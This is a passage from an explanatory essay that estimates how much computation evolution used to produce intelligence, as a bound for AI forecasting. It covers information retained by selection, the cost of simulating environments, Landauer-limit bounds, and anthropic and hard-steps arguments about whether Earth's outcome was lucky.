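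Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, counted DNA instead. They estimated that about 5e30 living cells contain 5.3e37 base pairs in total. Plants and microbes hold nearly all of it, and animals less than 1%. They count every copy because each organism interacts separately with its surroundings, so two identical bacteria contain twice as much information as one. That is a sensible way to measure the amount of activity in the living world, but a second copy of a genome adds nothing to the information natural selection has produced.

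They also calculated that if cells read all of this DNA at once, at 30 bases per second, their potential processing speed would be about 1e39 operations per second, although they stress that the real rate must be much lower. Lloyd and Reilly count elementary molecular changes that have a biological function, such as the making or breaking of a chemical bond. Dividing the energy from photosynthesis by the energy of a bond gives 1e33 to 1e35 changes per second for all of life, and 1e50 to 1e52 over its four billion years. Since reading a base requires making or breaking at least one bond, living things have at most one ten-thousandth of the energy needed to reach Landenmark and colleagues' potential speed.

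Even physicists who count roughly the same thing get very different numbers. Lloyd and Reilly were trying to verify a 2025 paper by Philip Kurian, whose lower bound is ten orders of magnitude below their result and whose upper bound is eight to ten orders above it. The lower bound counts only certain bursts of light in protein fibres within cells, while the upper bound assumes that all the mass-energy of living matter is used for computation. Estimates for a single brain also depend on what is counted. Lloyd and Reilly put the brain at 1e19 operations per second counting transmitter molecules binding at synapses, 1e15 to 1e18 counting the firing of neurons or synapses, and a few times 1e12 counting only the information in the pattern of firing.

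Lloyd and Reilly compare evolution's 1e50 molecular operations with the 1e14 to 1e15 bits of text used to train large language models. They conclude that it is perhaps too soon to expect AI to match the efficiency and sophistication of natural intelligence. But this compares operations with data. It would be fairer to compare the text with the information that evolution kept, which is much smaller.

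### How much selection kept

The human genome holds at most 6e9 bits, and 1e14 bits of text is more than 10,000 times that. Selection may have determined only a small part of the genome's bits.

Selection works by preventing some individuals from reproducing, and this limits how much information it can add. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with an average of 16 children. If the population is stable, all but two of the children must die or fail to breed. Narrowing 16 to two takes three halvings, so the selection pressure is three bits per generation.

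*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* recounts how Yudkowsky used this reasoning to estimate how much useful DNA a mammal can have. Each useful base has about a 1e-8 chance of being miscopied per generation, and selection has to remove the errors. If mammals have about one bit of selection pressure per generation, they can maintain at most 1e8 useful bases, or 25 megabytes.

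Sex loosens these limits by shuffling genes into new combinations, so one individual's failure to breed can remove many bad variants at once. In a model by the physicist David MacKay, a population without this shuffling gains about one bit per generation, while a sexual one can gain roughly the square root of its genome size. For a genome of 1e8 bits, that is 10,000 bits per generation. The model assumes that each gene adds a fixed amount to fitness regardless of the other genes, which is not true of real organisms.

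Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection changes the probabilities of different genetic outcomes from what they would be by chance. If selection fixes n bases exactly, for example, it has stored 2n bits. The most a population can gain in one generation is

k × N × C,

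where N is the number of individuals, k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents, and C measures in bits how much individuals differ in fitness. For 10,000 individuals with two parents each and a C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. In a million generations this would add up to 6e8 bits, a tenth of what the human genome can hold. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong, which is less efficient, and its direction may have changed. They also show that weak selection spread over many genes can maintain far more information than the older limits allow, so 25 megabytes is not a firm ceiling.

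The information created by natural selection is hard to measure directly from the genome. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) begins with a simple method. At least 7% of the human genome is under purifying selection, which means that small changes there tend to reduce fitness. The whole genome holds about 700 megabytes, so this part holds at least 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 books.

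They then explain why this method can greatly overstate the information gained from selection. In a standard model of evolution, a population begins with a random genome and keeps improving until any single change would make it worse. If bases act independently, about three-quarters of them change and the population reaches the best possible genome. If every base affects the value of every other, evolution soon gets stuck. A genome of 5 million bases then stops improving after about 17 beneficial mutations, and the rest of it is as random as at the start. Yet because any further change would be harmful, the simple method counts the whole genome, or 10 million bits, as information from selection. Real genomes lie somewhere between these extremes.

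### Why the counts disagree

The large numbers measure work or trials, while the small ones measure the information retained at the end. An animal's life may involve an enormous amount of neural activity, but selection depends only on how many offspring it leaves. In Hledík and colleagues' example, each individual contributes at most 0.06 bits to the genome. In gradient descent, by contrast, every training example can supply a correction for each parameter.

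Dividing 1e41 FLOP by the 4e8 bits in 49 megabytes gives more than 1e32 FLOP per bit. This exaggerates the inefficiency of natural selection, since most of the computation went into the genomes of other species, which also contain information. Still, the ratio shows that the amount of computation natural selection used is a very poor guide to how much another method would need to reach the same result.

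The count of neural operations is still the most useful for a forecaster, because it converts directly into computer time. Counts of molecules are relevant only if intelligence depends on that level of detail. Counts of stored information can't be converted into computer time until somebody specifies a learner and a way of testing it.

### Why far less might be enough

Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list many ways in which evolution was inefficient at producing it. Immune systems and parasites continually evolve in response to each other. Larger brains use energy and take longer to mature, so selection can favour less intelligent animals even where intelligence helps. In a very dangerous environment, few animals live long enough to benefit from learning. When a useful change spreads slowly, it delays the changes that build on it. Evolution also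 keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that an engineer could improve.

The test of fitness could take much less computation, as well as being less noisy. Natural selection usually took an animal's whole life to test whether it would breed, whereas a short test of reasoning might be enough to compare two candidates.

Cotra adds that populations were probably far too large for an efficient search, because food and space determined their size. Simulating smaller populations would save a lot of computation only if evolution ran far below the limit that Hledík and colleagues proved, which it may well have done. That limit is proportional to population size, and they point out that the same applies to genetic algorithms. If a search is already close to the limit, cutting the population to a tenth means it needs ten times as many generations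 to gain the same information, so the number of lives to simulate stays the same. Stronger selection can help only up to a point, because it uses up the variation that later progress needs.

In Hledík and colleagues' example, a population of ten thousand evolving for a million generations includes 1e10 lives. At 1e24 FLOP per human upbringing, simulating all of them would take about 1e34 FLOP, ten million times less than the evolution anchor. The example is a best case for storing information, and that information might not produce intelligence. The calculation also starts with animals that already have large brains.

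Cotra's other evidence comes from machine learning. At 3e24 FLOP/s, evolution took less than a tenth of a second to perform as much computation as AlphaStar's entire training. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. AlphaStar's skill at StarCraft II suggests that training is much more efficient, at least for a single game, though AlphaStar can't feed itself or reproduce as a jellyfish can.

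Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for estimating the savings, which they write could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. A saving of five orders of magnitude would reduce 1e41 FLOP to 1e36, and a saving of ten would reduce it to 1e31, which is Cotra's median for an ordinary network with a short horizon. A saving of 25 would leave 1e16 FLOP, or about ten seconds of activity in one human brain, which cannot be enough. A saving that large makes more sense at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's own range, where it would reduce 4e51 FLOP to 4e26. A forecaster therefore can't combine the lowest estimate of evolution's computation with the largest saving.

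## Adding the cost of simulating the world around them

The figure of 1e41 FLOP covers the computation done by nervous systems but leaves out the environment they responded to. Nuño Sempere argues in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) that this makes the figure too low. A neuron in an animal's skin fires because something touches the animal, so a developer who reruns evolution has to simulate the touch as well. Sempere compares this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose developers had to keep track of the board as well as run the neural network. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed the post, remarked that counting only the firing of neurons probably saves orders of magnitude of computation, but that nobody knows how to make the right neurons fire without simulating the environment.

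The objection matters most to people who, like Sempere, trust the evolutionary bound because evolution worked, since the process that worked included the surroundings. In a review of Bio Anchors summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin adds that a rerun would also need bodies, with senses and limbs to connect each brain to its world. Lin thought all this could take up a significant part of the total computation, but gave no figure.

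### How much detail the world needs

Sempere gives a very wide range for the computing power needed to simulate the environment. The low end is Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build in a world made of blocks. Its recommended processor and graphics card together perform about 5e11 FLOP/s. The high end is an Earth-sized planet with a complex atmosphere. For comparison, Sempere mentions a £1.2 billion supercomputer built only for weather and climate, which runs at 6e16 FLOP/s.

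Neither machine would add much to the bound of 1e41 FLOP. Over the 1e16 seconds that Cotra uses for the history of nervous systems, the Minecraft computer would perform 5e27 FLOP and the weather computer 6e32 FLOP, which is still less than a hundred-millionth of the bound.

Ahuja and Schmidt put the range at 5e27 to 4e29 FLOP. For the upper end, they multiplied the peak speed of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, by the duration of evolution. But the machine ran its simulations much faster than real time. It needed about 4e16 FLOP and 25 minutes to simulate one day of the global atmosphere, or roughly 5e11 FLOP per simulated second, the same as Minecraft. The simulation needs so little compute only because it divides the atmosphere into cells kilometres across, which are too coarse for a worm to learn anything from.

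The compute needed depends on how finely the developer divides the world. If every 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface had its own Minecraft computer, the roughly 5e12 computers would use 3e40 FLOP in total, about a third of the compute needed for the neurons. The computers would have to exchange data constantly as air, water and animals crossed between squares, but the estimate would stay near 1e41 FLOP. If each of Cotra's 1e21 nematodes had its own Minecraft computer, the total would be 5e48 FLOP, or 50 million times the compute needed for the neurons.

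In a conversation that Sempere reports, Misha Yagudin suggested a scale for judging how much it matters to leave out the environment. If simulating the environment takes a tenth as much computation as simulating the neurons, the omission is within the precision of the model. If it takes the same amount, the omission is concerning. At ten times as much it would be a mistake, and at 1e10 times as much it would be a disaster. By this standard, leaving out the computers for squares of land is close to harmless, while leaving out the computers for worms is well beyond the threshold for a mistake.

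Sempere proposed estimating the least detailed world in which natural selection could still produce intelligence, then calculating how much computation it would take to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt tried this for about 20 hours and gave up. They considered including only what human senses can perceive, but this would leave out microbes, which strongly influenced human evolution. A smaller planet would have fewer habitats and organisms, and therefore fewer mutations. Skipping periods in which little happened would save time, but nobody knows which periods those were. They also realised that using a minimal world would defeat the purpose of the anchor, because the estimate would then depend on a guess about how simple a world could still have produced intelligence.

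### Counting atoms

The blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that neurons don't deserve special treatment in the first place. During a childhood, the brain is what improves, so it makes sense to count what the brain does. During evolution, DNA is what improves. A neuron's activity matters only through its effect on whether the animal breeds, and the same is true of the heart, the gut and the weather. The post therefore counts atoms, with one operation per atom per second:

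1e28 atoms per person × 1e10 people × 1e6 for other life and the environment = 1e44 atoms

1e44 atoms × 1 FLOP/s per atom × 1e16 s = 1e60 FLOP.

The post gives 1e40 atoms and 1e70 FLOP. These numbers don't match the factors or each other, since 1e40 atoms would give 1e56 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt use 1e60 and treat 1e70 as a probable typo. But 1e70 may be a miscalculation, because the post also puts its result at about 1e30 times Cotra's, which fits 1e70. With the correct product, the ratio is 1e19.

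Both uncertain inputs are very rough. The post gives no basis for the factor of 1e6, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out. That factor brings the atom count to about half the number in the atmosphere, or less than a thousandth of the number in the oceans. One operation per atom per second is also far too few, as the post acknowledges, because each atom constantly affects the atoms around it. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (1e-15 seconds). Even at one operation per atom per step, the total would be 1e75 FLOP. So 1e60 FLOP is too low to be an upper bound on the compute needed to simulate life at the level of molecules, and is better read as a stand-in for the view that a rerun would have to include a great deal of chemistry.

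The argument for including chemistry also has a weakness. Selection acts on hearts as much as on brains, but this doesn't mean that a developer has to simulate both in the same detail. A few numbers can describe how well a heart pumps under effort, but there may be no such shortcut for a brain, whose behaviour is what the developer wants to improve. According to the post, there is little reason to think that AI developers will ever need 1e60 FLOP. Its conclusion is that forecasters should be less certain about dates.

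### What the Earth's energy could pay for

A different way to include all of life is to ask how much computation the Earth's energy could have supported. The forecaster Ege Erdil suggests this in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, and Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps. The method relies on Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics requires for erasing one bit of information. Computers erase bits all the time. For example, a program that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum has lost the information about which two numbers it started with. Each erased bit costs at least

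E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. The energy has to leave the computer as heat, as *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* explains. At 300 K, a warm room, the cost is about 3e-21 joules.

Erdil's calculation then goes as follows:

1. The Earth absorbs about 4e24 joules of sunlight per year and radiates nearly the same amount back into space.
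2. At 3 K, the temperature of deep space, this energy would pay for 1e47 erasures per year.
3. The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, which makes each erasure 100 times more expensive and leaves 1e45 per year.
4. One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures, which leaves 1e42 to 1e43 FLOP per year.
5. Real physical systems use 1e4 to 1e5 times the minimum energy, which leaves 1e37 to 1e39.
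6. Evolution used only a hundredth to a thousandth of the Earth's energy, which leaves 1e34 to 1e37.

Erdil's overall figure corresponds to 1e36 FLOP per year, or 1e45 FLOP over a billion years. The ranges in the list give totals from 1e43 to 1e46 FLOP, and Erdil considers 1e45 large enough to be safe.

Only the first three steps are physics, and alone they give a much weaker limit of 1e54 erasures in a billion years. The other nine orders of magnitude come from Erdil's judgement about how inefficient life is. For brains, at least, this judgement seems about right. According to Open Philanthropy's notes on a conversation with the physicist Jared Kaplan, a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 1e22 erasures per second. If it does the work of 1e15 FLOP/s, it has energy for 1e7 erasures per FLOP. Erdil's fourth and fifth steps together allow for 1e6 to 1e8.

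People disagree about how much of this gap is real inefficiency. A commenter on Erdil's post argues that Landauer's minimum is misleading, because a reliable switch needs more than 50 times as much energy and most of a real computer's energy goes into its wiring. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies to this commenter that brains are still far from the limit. The answer has little effect on the bound, which depends on how much computation brains and other living things do per joule, whatever keeps them from doing more.

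### Brains and bodies as the exchange rate

Ahuja and Schmidt used the same method to get 6e40 FLOP for the brain and 2e40 for the body, but with the efficiency of a real system instead of Landauer's limit. Their best guesses were lower, at 9e37 and 2e37. They recommended that anyone who accepts the method use about 2e40 instead of Cotra's 1e41.

The method as described gives a much larger number than 6e40 FLOP. The Earth absorbs 4e24 joules per year, or 4e33 joules in a billion years. At a brain's 5e13 FLOP per joule, that is 2e47 FLOP. Getting 6e40 requires assuming that only about one joule in three million was available for computation.

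It is more natural to assume that life could use all the energy photosynthesis captured. By Lloyd and Reilly's figures, that is 3e30 to 3e31 joules over a billion years, or 2e44 to 2e45 FLOP at the brain's efficiency. A whole body uses about 100 watts to do the same thinking, so using the body's efficiency instead gives a result five times lower. These conversions therefore support a bound close to Erdil's 1e45.

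### Limits on life and limits on simulating it

Even if living things performed at most 1e45 FLOP, simulating their history on a digital computer could take more. Ahuja and Schmidt list Erdil's figure under simulations of the whole Earth, but they warn that it probably leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment, because simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself.

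For example, a glass of water standing on a table at room temperature uses no energy and erases no bits on balance, so Landauer's limit implies that it performs no computation. But the glass contains about 2e25 atoms, and a program that tracked each of them at only one operation per second would need 2e25 FLOP/s, more than Cotra's estimate for all her nematodes. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, while the compute a simulation needs depends on how much detail the program has to update. The estimate based on counting atoms can therefore exceed Erdil's figure by 15 orders of magnitude without contradicting physics.

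Researchers have used a similar inference for single brains. Joe Carlsmith's report on brain computation for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) calls this the "limit method". It uses the brain's energy budget and Landauer's limit to cap the FLOP/s needed to match what a brain can do. Carlsmith asked several physicists about the method, and Kaplan thought it gave a very reasonable loose upper bound on the computation a brain performs. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel mentions some dispute about Landauer's limit itself, because whether its basic assumptions hold in the real world is a subtle question. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records Wolpert's view that people are "basically clueless" about how the brain's computation works.

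The inference is more plausible for a brain than for a planet. A program meant to reproduce what a brain can do could ignore any molecular motion that doesn't affect behaviour. A developer rerunning evolution could also ignore the molecules in a glass of water, but only if they knew which details of the world affect who survives. Erdil's figure is therefore a reasonable bound for a developer who can replace the physics with shortcuts that preserve the outcome, but one who doesn't know the shortcuts might have to simulate the physics and could need far more computation.

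A budget of 1e45 FLOP spread over 1e16 seconds provides 1e29 FLOP/s. This could give each nematode 1e8 FLOP/s for its body and surroundings, 10,000 times what Cotra allows for its nervous system. Alternatively, it could supply the equivalent of about 400 computers running Minecraft for every square metre of the Earth's surface. A developer with this budget could simulate a very detailed world, though not down to individual atoms.

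### Using a simpler world

Cotra argues that simulating the environment will probably take little compute because developers won't copy nature. Her formula for training compute has no term for running the environment, and she defends this omission separately for different kinds of training.

For a model that works only with text, code, images, audio or video, the environment is a stored sequence of symbols or pixels, and supplying the next one takes almost no computation. Training GPT-3, for example, took about 1e12 FLOP per token, while supplying each token only required reading a few bytes.

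Cotra also thinks that some abstract mathematical environments could take very little compute to run but be rich enough to support extremely intelligent agents. Go illustrates how this might work. Its rules fit into a short program, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play better than any person by playing only against itself. Its opponent, the difficult part of its environment, improved along with it, without DeepMind having to design anything new. Cotra expects low-compute environments of these kinds to be enough to train a transformative model, though she is not confident.

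Even if training requires a rich simulated world, she expects the model to account for most of the computation. In 2020, agents that played video games took roughly as much computation as the games themselves. Those agents were far from perfect, so developers could have used larger models before they needed more elaborate games. When several intelligent agents have to interact, they can all be copies of one model.

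This is a good defence of the anchors that start from ordinary neural networks, since developers already train those networks on text and games. It is less convincing for the evolution anchor, which is meant for the case where human designers do no better than natural selection. A developer might need as much trial and error as evolution did and still be able to design a world that takes far less computation than nature's, but that would be a slightly odd combination. Also, only the Earth is known to have produced general intelligence, so a forecaster who substitutes a game for it gets a lower estimate but loses the evidence that the process is enough. Whether anyone could design a suitable substitute is a separate question from how much computation it would take to run.

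Even if the simulated environment had to copy nature, Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP already includes part of the computation needed. Other animals make up much of an animal's environment, and the estimate covers their nervous systems, though not their bodies.

A total of 1e41 FLOP is fair if a world that takes little compute to simulate would be enough. The total rises to 1e45 FLOP if the simulation includes a detailed living world, and to 1e60 FLOP or more if evolution depended on chemistry everywhere.

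| Estimate | Total, FLOP | What it includes | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, body efficiency | 2e40 | A very small share of the Earth's energy, converted at the rate of a human body | Not included |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain efficiency | 6e40 | The same, converted at the rate of a human brain | Not included |
| Cotra | 1e41 | All nervous systems since the first neurons | Treated as negligible |
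| Cotra plus one Minecraft world | 1e41 | The same, plus 5e27 for the game | One simple world for all animals |
| Cotra plus a Minecraft computer per 100 square metres | 1.3e41 | The same, plus 3e40 for the computers | The whole surface of the Earth, in moderate detail |
| Erdil | 1e45 | All information processing by living things | Included only if shortcuts can replace the physics |
| Cotra plus a Minecraft computer per nematode | 5e48 | Nervous systems, plus a separate simulation for each animal | Detailed wherever there is an animal |
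| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | 1e60 | 1e44 atoms at one operation per second | Included, but with far too few operations per atom |

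## Checking whether Earth's history was a lucky case

Each estimate so far covers a single run of evolution, the one that led to people. A developer who reran evolution would need the second run to succeed too. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 1e20 of the planets that have life. Anyone living on one of those rare planets would still find that evolution had produced intelligence there, just as they would if it did so on every planet with life. If intelligence is that rare, a rerun using 1e41 FLOP would almost certainly fail, and repeating it until one run succeeded would take about 1e61 FLOP.

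In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could have existed even if no animal had evolved sonar, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve. But a planet where intelligence never evolved has nobody on it to study its history, so finding intelligence on Earth is much weaker evidence that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve.

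Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life evolve such brains. In the other, workable designs are so rare that such brains evolve on only one planet in 1e1000. Whether we can tell from Earth's history which possibility is true depends partly on an unsettled question in philosophy.

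### Reasoning from one's own existence

Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of these people, you know the set-up, and you find that your room number is between 1 and 10.

The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in some reference class, such as all the people God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then see that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because those rooms would hold everyone after heads but only 1% of people after tails.

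Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails is then 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number, and seeing a low number makes them equally likely.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't by itself change the odds that it evolves easily, because every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, however hard that was. The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be about 1e1000 times as many observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one, the conclusion would hardly change. But Shulman and Bostrom note that if intelligence were very common and quick to evolve, people might expect to see aliens, or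 to find themselves on a younger planet. Intelligence could therefore still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

A forecaster who accepts the self-indication assumption needs little or no correction for luck. But the assumption leads to enormous confidence on almost no evidence. For example, if you give any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, you must be certain that you live in one.

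Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, avoid that result. They multiply the probability that someone with your exact memories exists by the probability of being that person out of all observers. A larger population raises the first probability and lowers the second by the same factor, so its size cancels out. What remains is proportional to

1 − (1 − p)^S,

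where S is the number of suitable planets and p is the chance that observers arise on any one of them. This is the probability that there are observers anywhere. If there are 1e22 suitable planets, it is practically 1 whether p is one half or 1e-20. Our existence therefore counts only against values of p so low that the universe would probably contain no observers at all. On this approach, as on the self-sampling assumption, a forecaster has to look for other evidence that Earth was not lucky.

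### Animals that became clever independently

The selection effect guarantees that people will find every necessary step in their own ancestry, but not that they will find similar abilities in other branches of the tree of life. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look at convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same trait.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows split from our lineage about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, crows and parrots with brains of 1 to 25 grams match the abilities of great apes such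 as chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. The *NSF Workshop Report* on animal intelligence (2025) describes how the birds' brains are also laid out differently, with clusters of nerve cells where mammals have a layered cortex.

This is good evidence that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to get from the worm to something like a crow. The evidence is weaker if the animals only behave alike. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) criticises treating enlarged brain regions in mammals, birds and octopuses as general-purpose "onboard computers". Shulman and Bostrom cite chess programs, which beat people at chess but are no help in building a general intelligence. A crow's brain might likewise be a design that evolution could not easily extend to human-level intelligence.

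All these animals also inherited whatever luck their common ancestor had. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. That ancestor's nervous system may similarly have been unusually easy to build on. Finally, no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that doing so is hard, because humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and all their closest relatives who shared it have died out.

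Shulman's slides leave three explanations open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there is a hard step between crows and people, or the worm had a lucky design.

### What the dates show

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed another test in 1983. Nobody knows how long intelligence usually takes to evolve, but there is no obvious reason it should take about as long as the Sun lasts. If it usually took much less time, people should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it usually took much more, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to produce it late. People did appear late, so Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

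To make this precise, Carter assumed that evolution has to pass through a number of hard steps. A hard step is a necessary event that happens at random and takes longer, on average, than the whole period in which the planet is habitable. If there is one such step, its chance of happening is roughly proportional to the time available, T. If there are N, and they have to happen in order, the chance of completing them all is roughly

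P ≈ (T/τ₁) × (T/τ₂) × … × (T/τ_N) / N!,

where each τ is the average wait for one step. The chance therefore grows as T to the power N, and doubling the time multiplies it by 2^N.

On the planets that succeed, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, even if they differ greatly in difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take between 36 seconds and 100 hours, and we only hear about burglars who succeed. In the successful attempts, each hard lock takes about the same time, typically 12 to 18 minutes, and about that much time is left over at the end. The hard locks would take similar times even if one of them normally took a million years.

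The leftover time gives an estimate of N. With N hard steps, the last one happens on average after a fraction N/(N+1) of the habitable period. Carter originally took this period to be 10 billion years, which suggested one or two steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he used a newer figure of about 6 billion years and estimated four to eight steps, with a best fit of five or six. Shulman and Bostrom put the limit at fewer than eight, but this limit is not strict. With 1.1 billion years left and seven hard steps, intelligence would appear as early as it did on Earth on 21% of the planets where it appears at all. With ten steps, it would still do so on 11% of them.

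The spacing also limits how many hard steps could be recent. If six hard steps preceded the last one and occurred at random times over 4.5 billion years, the chance that any of the six occurred within the past 6 million years is below 1%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

Erdil, whose figure of 1e45 FLOP came up in the last section, suggested more tentatively that the change from apes to humans was too fast to include a hard step. This follows only if apes had to evolve before the step could happen. If any fairly clever animal could have taken it, the step may have been possible for hundreds of millions of years before it happened. The earth scientist Andrew Watson (2025) takes this view in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. He sees no fundamental reason why a technological species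 could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years, and therefore counts the emergence of humans as a hard step.

### How much longer a second run might take

A simulated planet doesn't have to become uninhabitable as its sun ages, so a developer could run one simulation for longer instead of starting many new ones. If there are several hard steps, this saves an enormous amount of computation. Erdil illustrates this using Hanson's estimate that civilisations which expand visibly through space arise about a billion light years apart. He assumes that a region of that size contains 1e20 planets, so each planet has a chance of about 1e-20 of producing such a civilisation. Raising this to roughly even odds requires increasing the available time by a factor of 10^(20/N), where N is the number of hard steps.

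| Hard steps, N | Share of successful planets where intelligence appears as early as on Earth | Extra time needed if the chance is 1e-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1e20 times |
| 2 | 65% | 1e10 times |
| 4 | 42% | 1e5 times |
| 7 | 22% | 700 times |
| 10 | 11% | 100 times |

With ten steps, the total would rise from 1e41 FLOP to only 1e43. If there were just one step, extra time would be no better than extra planets, and the total would be 1e61 FLOP.

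The power law is only approximate once success becomes likely, but this makes little difference when the steps are equally hard. Ten such steps would each take about 22 times the available time, or 220 times in total, compared with 100 in the table.

Unequal steps are a much bigger problem. Without a deadline, the average time to finish is τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N, so the hardest step dominates. Suppose nine of the ten steps each take only twice the available time on average. For the overall chance to be 1e-20, the tenth must take, on average, tens of billions of times as long as the planet has. The dates of the steps on Earth would look much the same whether the steps were equally hard or not, just as nobody could tell from the burglar's times which lock was hardest. So even somebody who knew that N was 10 could not be sure that a factor of 100 was enough.

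The model also assumes that each step has a constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete, and that evolution never loses what it has gained. In reality, an asteroid might wipe out the only species with a vital innovation, although a developer could leave out asteroids or restore a saved copy.

Dead ends are harder to deal with. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the first nervous system to evolve takes over the available niches and shuts out better designs. If most first designs can't lead to intelligence, most planets get stuck, and the developer has to start again rather than run them for longer. If only one first design in a thousand is good, that takes about a thousand runs. The dates don't rule this out, and neither do the clever animals, because they all inherited the same early nervous system.

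On the other hand, 1e-20 is probably too pessimistic. It counts every planet, including those never suitable for life, while a developer copying Earth would start with a suitable one. It is also the chance of a civilisation that spreads visibly through space, which takes much more than human-level intelligence. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson puts the rate of such civilisations at roughly one per million galaxies, or one per 1e17 stars if each galaxy has 100 billion stars.

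### Whether there were any hard steps

Earth scientists have recently challenged the hard-steps model. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people appeared late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. According to the version published in 2025, the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. On this account, the relevant waiting time is much shorter than Carter assumed.

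The usual candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. Biologists often infer that these were improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first species to make a breakthrough may have occupied the niche and kept others from making it, or the breakthrough may have happened more than once without the other cases leaving a trace. For instance, the ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic parts by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would not know about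 them.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Hanson replies that any individual step might well have been waiting for the right conditions, but that this doesn't explain why the gaps between the major changes are roughly equal to each other and similar to the time that life on Earth has left. Without hard steps, that would be a remarkable coincidence. He adds that something must explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations. If it isn't a series of hard steps, it may be what he calls a try-once step, in which a planet enters a state early on and stays there. This would be worse for a forecaster than a hard step, because extra time wouldn't make a planet more likely to pass it.

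Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays but keeps the hard steps. After photosynthesis evolved, for example, it took perhaps 500 million years for oxygen to build up in the air. If D is the total delay, the last step should come on average at

(N × T + D) / (N + 1).

With T at 5.7 billion years and people appearing after 80% of it, the best fit is four steps without delays and between two and three with delays of 1.5 billion years. Watson suggests three steps: photosynthesis, complex cells and humans. Three seems a reasonable compromise, but it makes Erdil's correction larger. If the overall chance is still 1e-20, three steps require about 5 million times as long, and two require 1e10 times as long.

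Observations of other planets may eventually settle some of this. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, but Watson thinks astronomers will almost certainly find none produced by life.

Researchers also disagree about how readily life begins, where the dates are more informative. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, calculates odds of at least 13 to 1 that life starts quickly under Earth-like conditions, based on a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. Brewer and colleagues consider life's early start weaker evidence. They assume that life took 500 million years to appear, and in one of the formulas they discuss, the best-fitting rate explains this only about three times as well as an extremely low rate does. The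 disagreement hardly matters for a count that begins with the first neurons.

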